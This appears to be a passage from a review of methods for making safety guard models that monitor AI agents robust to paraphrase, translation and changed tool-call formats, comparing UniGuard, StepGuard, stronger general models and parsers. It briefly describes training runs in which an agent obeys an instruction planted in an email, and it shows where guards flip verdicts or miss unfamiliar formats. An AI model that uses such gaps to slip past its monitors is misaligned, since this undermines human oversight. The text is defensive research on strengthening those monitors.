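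Even this comparison is imprecise, because the groups depend on the guard's own scores, which training changes, so the "confidently safe" answers after training may not be the same ones as before. Regrouping alone can greatly change a group's flip rate. The paper's appendix proves that temperature scaling, which rescales a guard's confidence, can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Yet after temperature scaling, ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous group dropped from 50% to 3%, because the group now contained different answers. A flip rate over all answers, or over groups fixed before training, would avoid the problem.

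The quality of the paraphrases matters more in training than in testing. If the filter accepts sentences with different meanings, training on them will make the guard ignore the difference. After training, the larger Llama Guard 3 scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.12 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.44, so it now flags both, although the second is ordinary security advice.

### Training on several views of one case

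A guard for an agent may have to handle inputs that differ by more than paraphrase, such as a user's request and a long tool log. Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard, a small guard with 0.6 billion parameters, to handle such varied inputs. They had a language model turn 1,000 cases from public safety datasets into conversations, agent traces and multi-agent traces, in addition to the original prompts and responses. This produced 8,482 training examples, including 5,986 traces.

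The views are not all benign transformations of each other. From one case, the generator could write a trace in which the agent does something harmful and another in which it behaves well. Pham and colleagues therefore treat two views as partners only if they share both the case and the label. The model turns each view i into a list of numbers zᵢ, and a contrastive loss pulls partners together:

loss for view i and partner p = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

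Here zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar the model's representations of the two views are, the sum runs over the other views in the same training batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss is small when a view is more similar to its partner than to the other views in the batch. Another term penalises the guard for being more confident about one view than its results on the partner views justify.

The researchers tested the guard on ATBench's long agent runs and on two benchmarks that ask whether behaviour violates a policy given in the prompt. These are the F1 scores:

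| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Trained on the views with an ordinary loss | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| With the contrastive loss added | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| With the confidence term as well (UniGuard) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| UniGuard without single-agent traces in training | 62.4 | 60.5 | 73.8 | 65.5 |

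UniGuard gained 45 points on average. About 32 of them came from ordinary training on the new data, and most of the rest came from the contrastive loss. A simpler penalty for inconsistent predictions, closer to what Pinneri and Louizos used, worked about as well as the contrastive loss, coming within 0.7 points of UniGuard on every benchmark.

Pham and colleagues call the three benchmarks unseen interfaces, meaning that the log format or the policy is new, even if the guard trained on the same general kind of record. UniGuard had trained on thousands of agent traces, so ATBench tests it on a new trace format and new content. The researchers removed one view at a time, so they never removed both kinds of trace together. Testing a version trained only on prompts, responses and conversations would show whether the method can prepare a guard for a kind of record absent from its training.

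UniGuard's F1 score of 66.4 on ATBench is hard to interpret, because a program that calls every run unsafe would get the same score. The benchmark has 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *ATBench*), so such a program would have a recall of 100% and be right in 49.7% of its flags. The match doesn't prove that UniGuard flags everything. Its F1 score rises to 75 on the 73% of runs where it is most confident, so its scores carry some information. But its false-positive rate could still be very high, and F1 alone isn't enough to tell.

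The study also reports no flip rates. Its closest measure tests whether the model represents two views of a case similarly. For each view in a development set, the researchers found the example of a different kind with the most similar representation. That example came from the same case 2.7% of the time before training and 39.5% after, or 27.1% after training without the contrastive loss. The trained UniGuard can therefore partly match different forms of a case, but similar representations don't guarantee the same verdict.

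### Same history, different action

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) holds the history fixed and varies the action, rather than showing the guard one case in several forms. A language model first writes a run in which the agent takes one specific unsafe step, such as obeying an instruction planted in an email. The researchers keep everything before that step and generate two alternative endings, one in which the agent refuses and another in which it recognises the danger and continues the user's task safely. They also add a separate harmless run that uses the same tools.

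The three endings share a history but have different labels, so alarming text in the history can't predict the label. Because of the harmless run, the tools can't predict it either. One comparison suggests that removing these shortcuts from the training data helped. Adding the harmless runs raised the F1 score on AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2 with the same number of training examples. A second training stage gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard currently judges less accurately. This narrowed the gap between the two accuracies from 13 points under standard reinforcement learning to 8.

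In ToolRosetta, StepGuard was the only specialised guard whose error rates did not clearly change when actions became shell commands. Training on matched histories could explain this stability, but so could three other features of its training. Zheng and colleagues list a tool called shell_command among 15 sensitive tools for which they built extra pairs, each matching an unsafe use with an authorised one, so StepGuard had already seen harmless shell commands. Its training data also cover 5,078 tools, and the balancing stage may have moved its verdicts away from the threshold.

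StepGuard was about as stable on Python calls, which is weak evidence that shell examples alone don't explain its stability, though Python also disturbed the other guards less. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not retrain StepGuard, so their test can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the test after retraining it without the shell pairs would help distinguish them. Testing a version trained without the matched histories would test the main idea directly.

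### Using a stronger general-purpose model

The simplest option is to replace the guard with a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed no repair for either the shell form or translated requests, although Gemini was stable under translation because it didn't need the request. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) finds a similar ranking among models that judge answers to general-knowledge questions. Across 22 languages, GPT-6.1 agreed with its own English verdicts 97.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Jev, a much cheaper judge, and 85.7% for a Qwen model. Jev's agreement fell to 77.5% in Yoruba, so choosing a cheaper judge may reduce consistency most in the languages with the least text.

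Despite its stability, GPT-5.4 was less accurate than the much smaller StepGuard in tests by Zheng and colleagues. StepGuard's accuracy was 95.7% on AgentDojo steps and 73.8% on AgentHarm steps, compared with 93.9% and 68.8% for GPT-5.4. General-purpose models also differ greatly in caution. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have F1 scores within two points of each other on ATBench, but the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 40% of the safe runs and Gemini 3 Flash about 18%.

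The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues report 73.7% accuracy for GPT-5.4 on ATBench, while Zheng and colleagues report 65.9%. Both groups tested all 1,000 runs, so the difference probably comes from the instructions or settings. A developer who switches to a general-purpose model therefore still has to tune and test the monitoring prompt.

Cost and delay are the main reasons to keep a small guard. StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per tool call, or 2.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, which was 7% of total task time. TS-Guard took 0.9 seconds per call. Zheng and colleagues did not time GPT-5.4, so these figures don't show how much slower a large model would be.

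A compromise is to send only low-confidence cases to the stronger model, but this works only if the confidence threshold carries over to new traffic. Pham and colleagues chose a threshold that let UniGuard classify at least 80% of cases in their development data alone. On the three new benchmarks, it still classified 73% to 78% alone. Without the confidence term in training, that share fell to between 34% and 42%, which would have left most cases to the stronger model. But UniGuard's F1 score on the cases it classified alone was only 67 to 82, so many of its high-confidence classifications were wrong.

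### What each repair assumes

| Repair | What the developer must know beforehand | Test on forms absent from preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The exact rule that reverses each form | None; exact on the forms it covers |
| Translation into English | The language, and a translator that is reliable in it | No paired test on agent guards |
| Consistency training | How to generate changes of a similar kind | Four new styles: fewer flips on unsafe answers, more on safe ones for half the guards |
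| Multi-view training | The kinds of record the guard will read | New log formats and policies: higher F1, flip rates unknown |
| Matched histories, different actions | Which tools and contexts might become shortcuts | Python and shell: stable, but training included a shell tool |
| Stronger model | Nothing about the transformation | Python, shell and translation: error rates within 3.4 points for Gemini and Claude |

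The order in this table is not a ranking. A team that controls its agent's software knows exactly how the agent writes tool calls, so a parser takes less work and is more reliable than any retraining. The team cannot control its users' languages or phrasing, so it has to rely on a guard that generalises to handle that variation.

The repairs also differ in how they fail. When a parser can't recover a valid call, the developer can see that it failed and send the content to a stronger model or a person. A retrained guard still returns a verdict on an unfamiliar form, so the developer can learn that the repair doesn't work on that form only by testing matched pairs in it.
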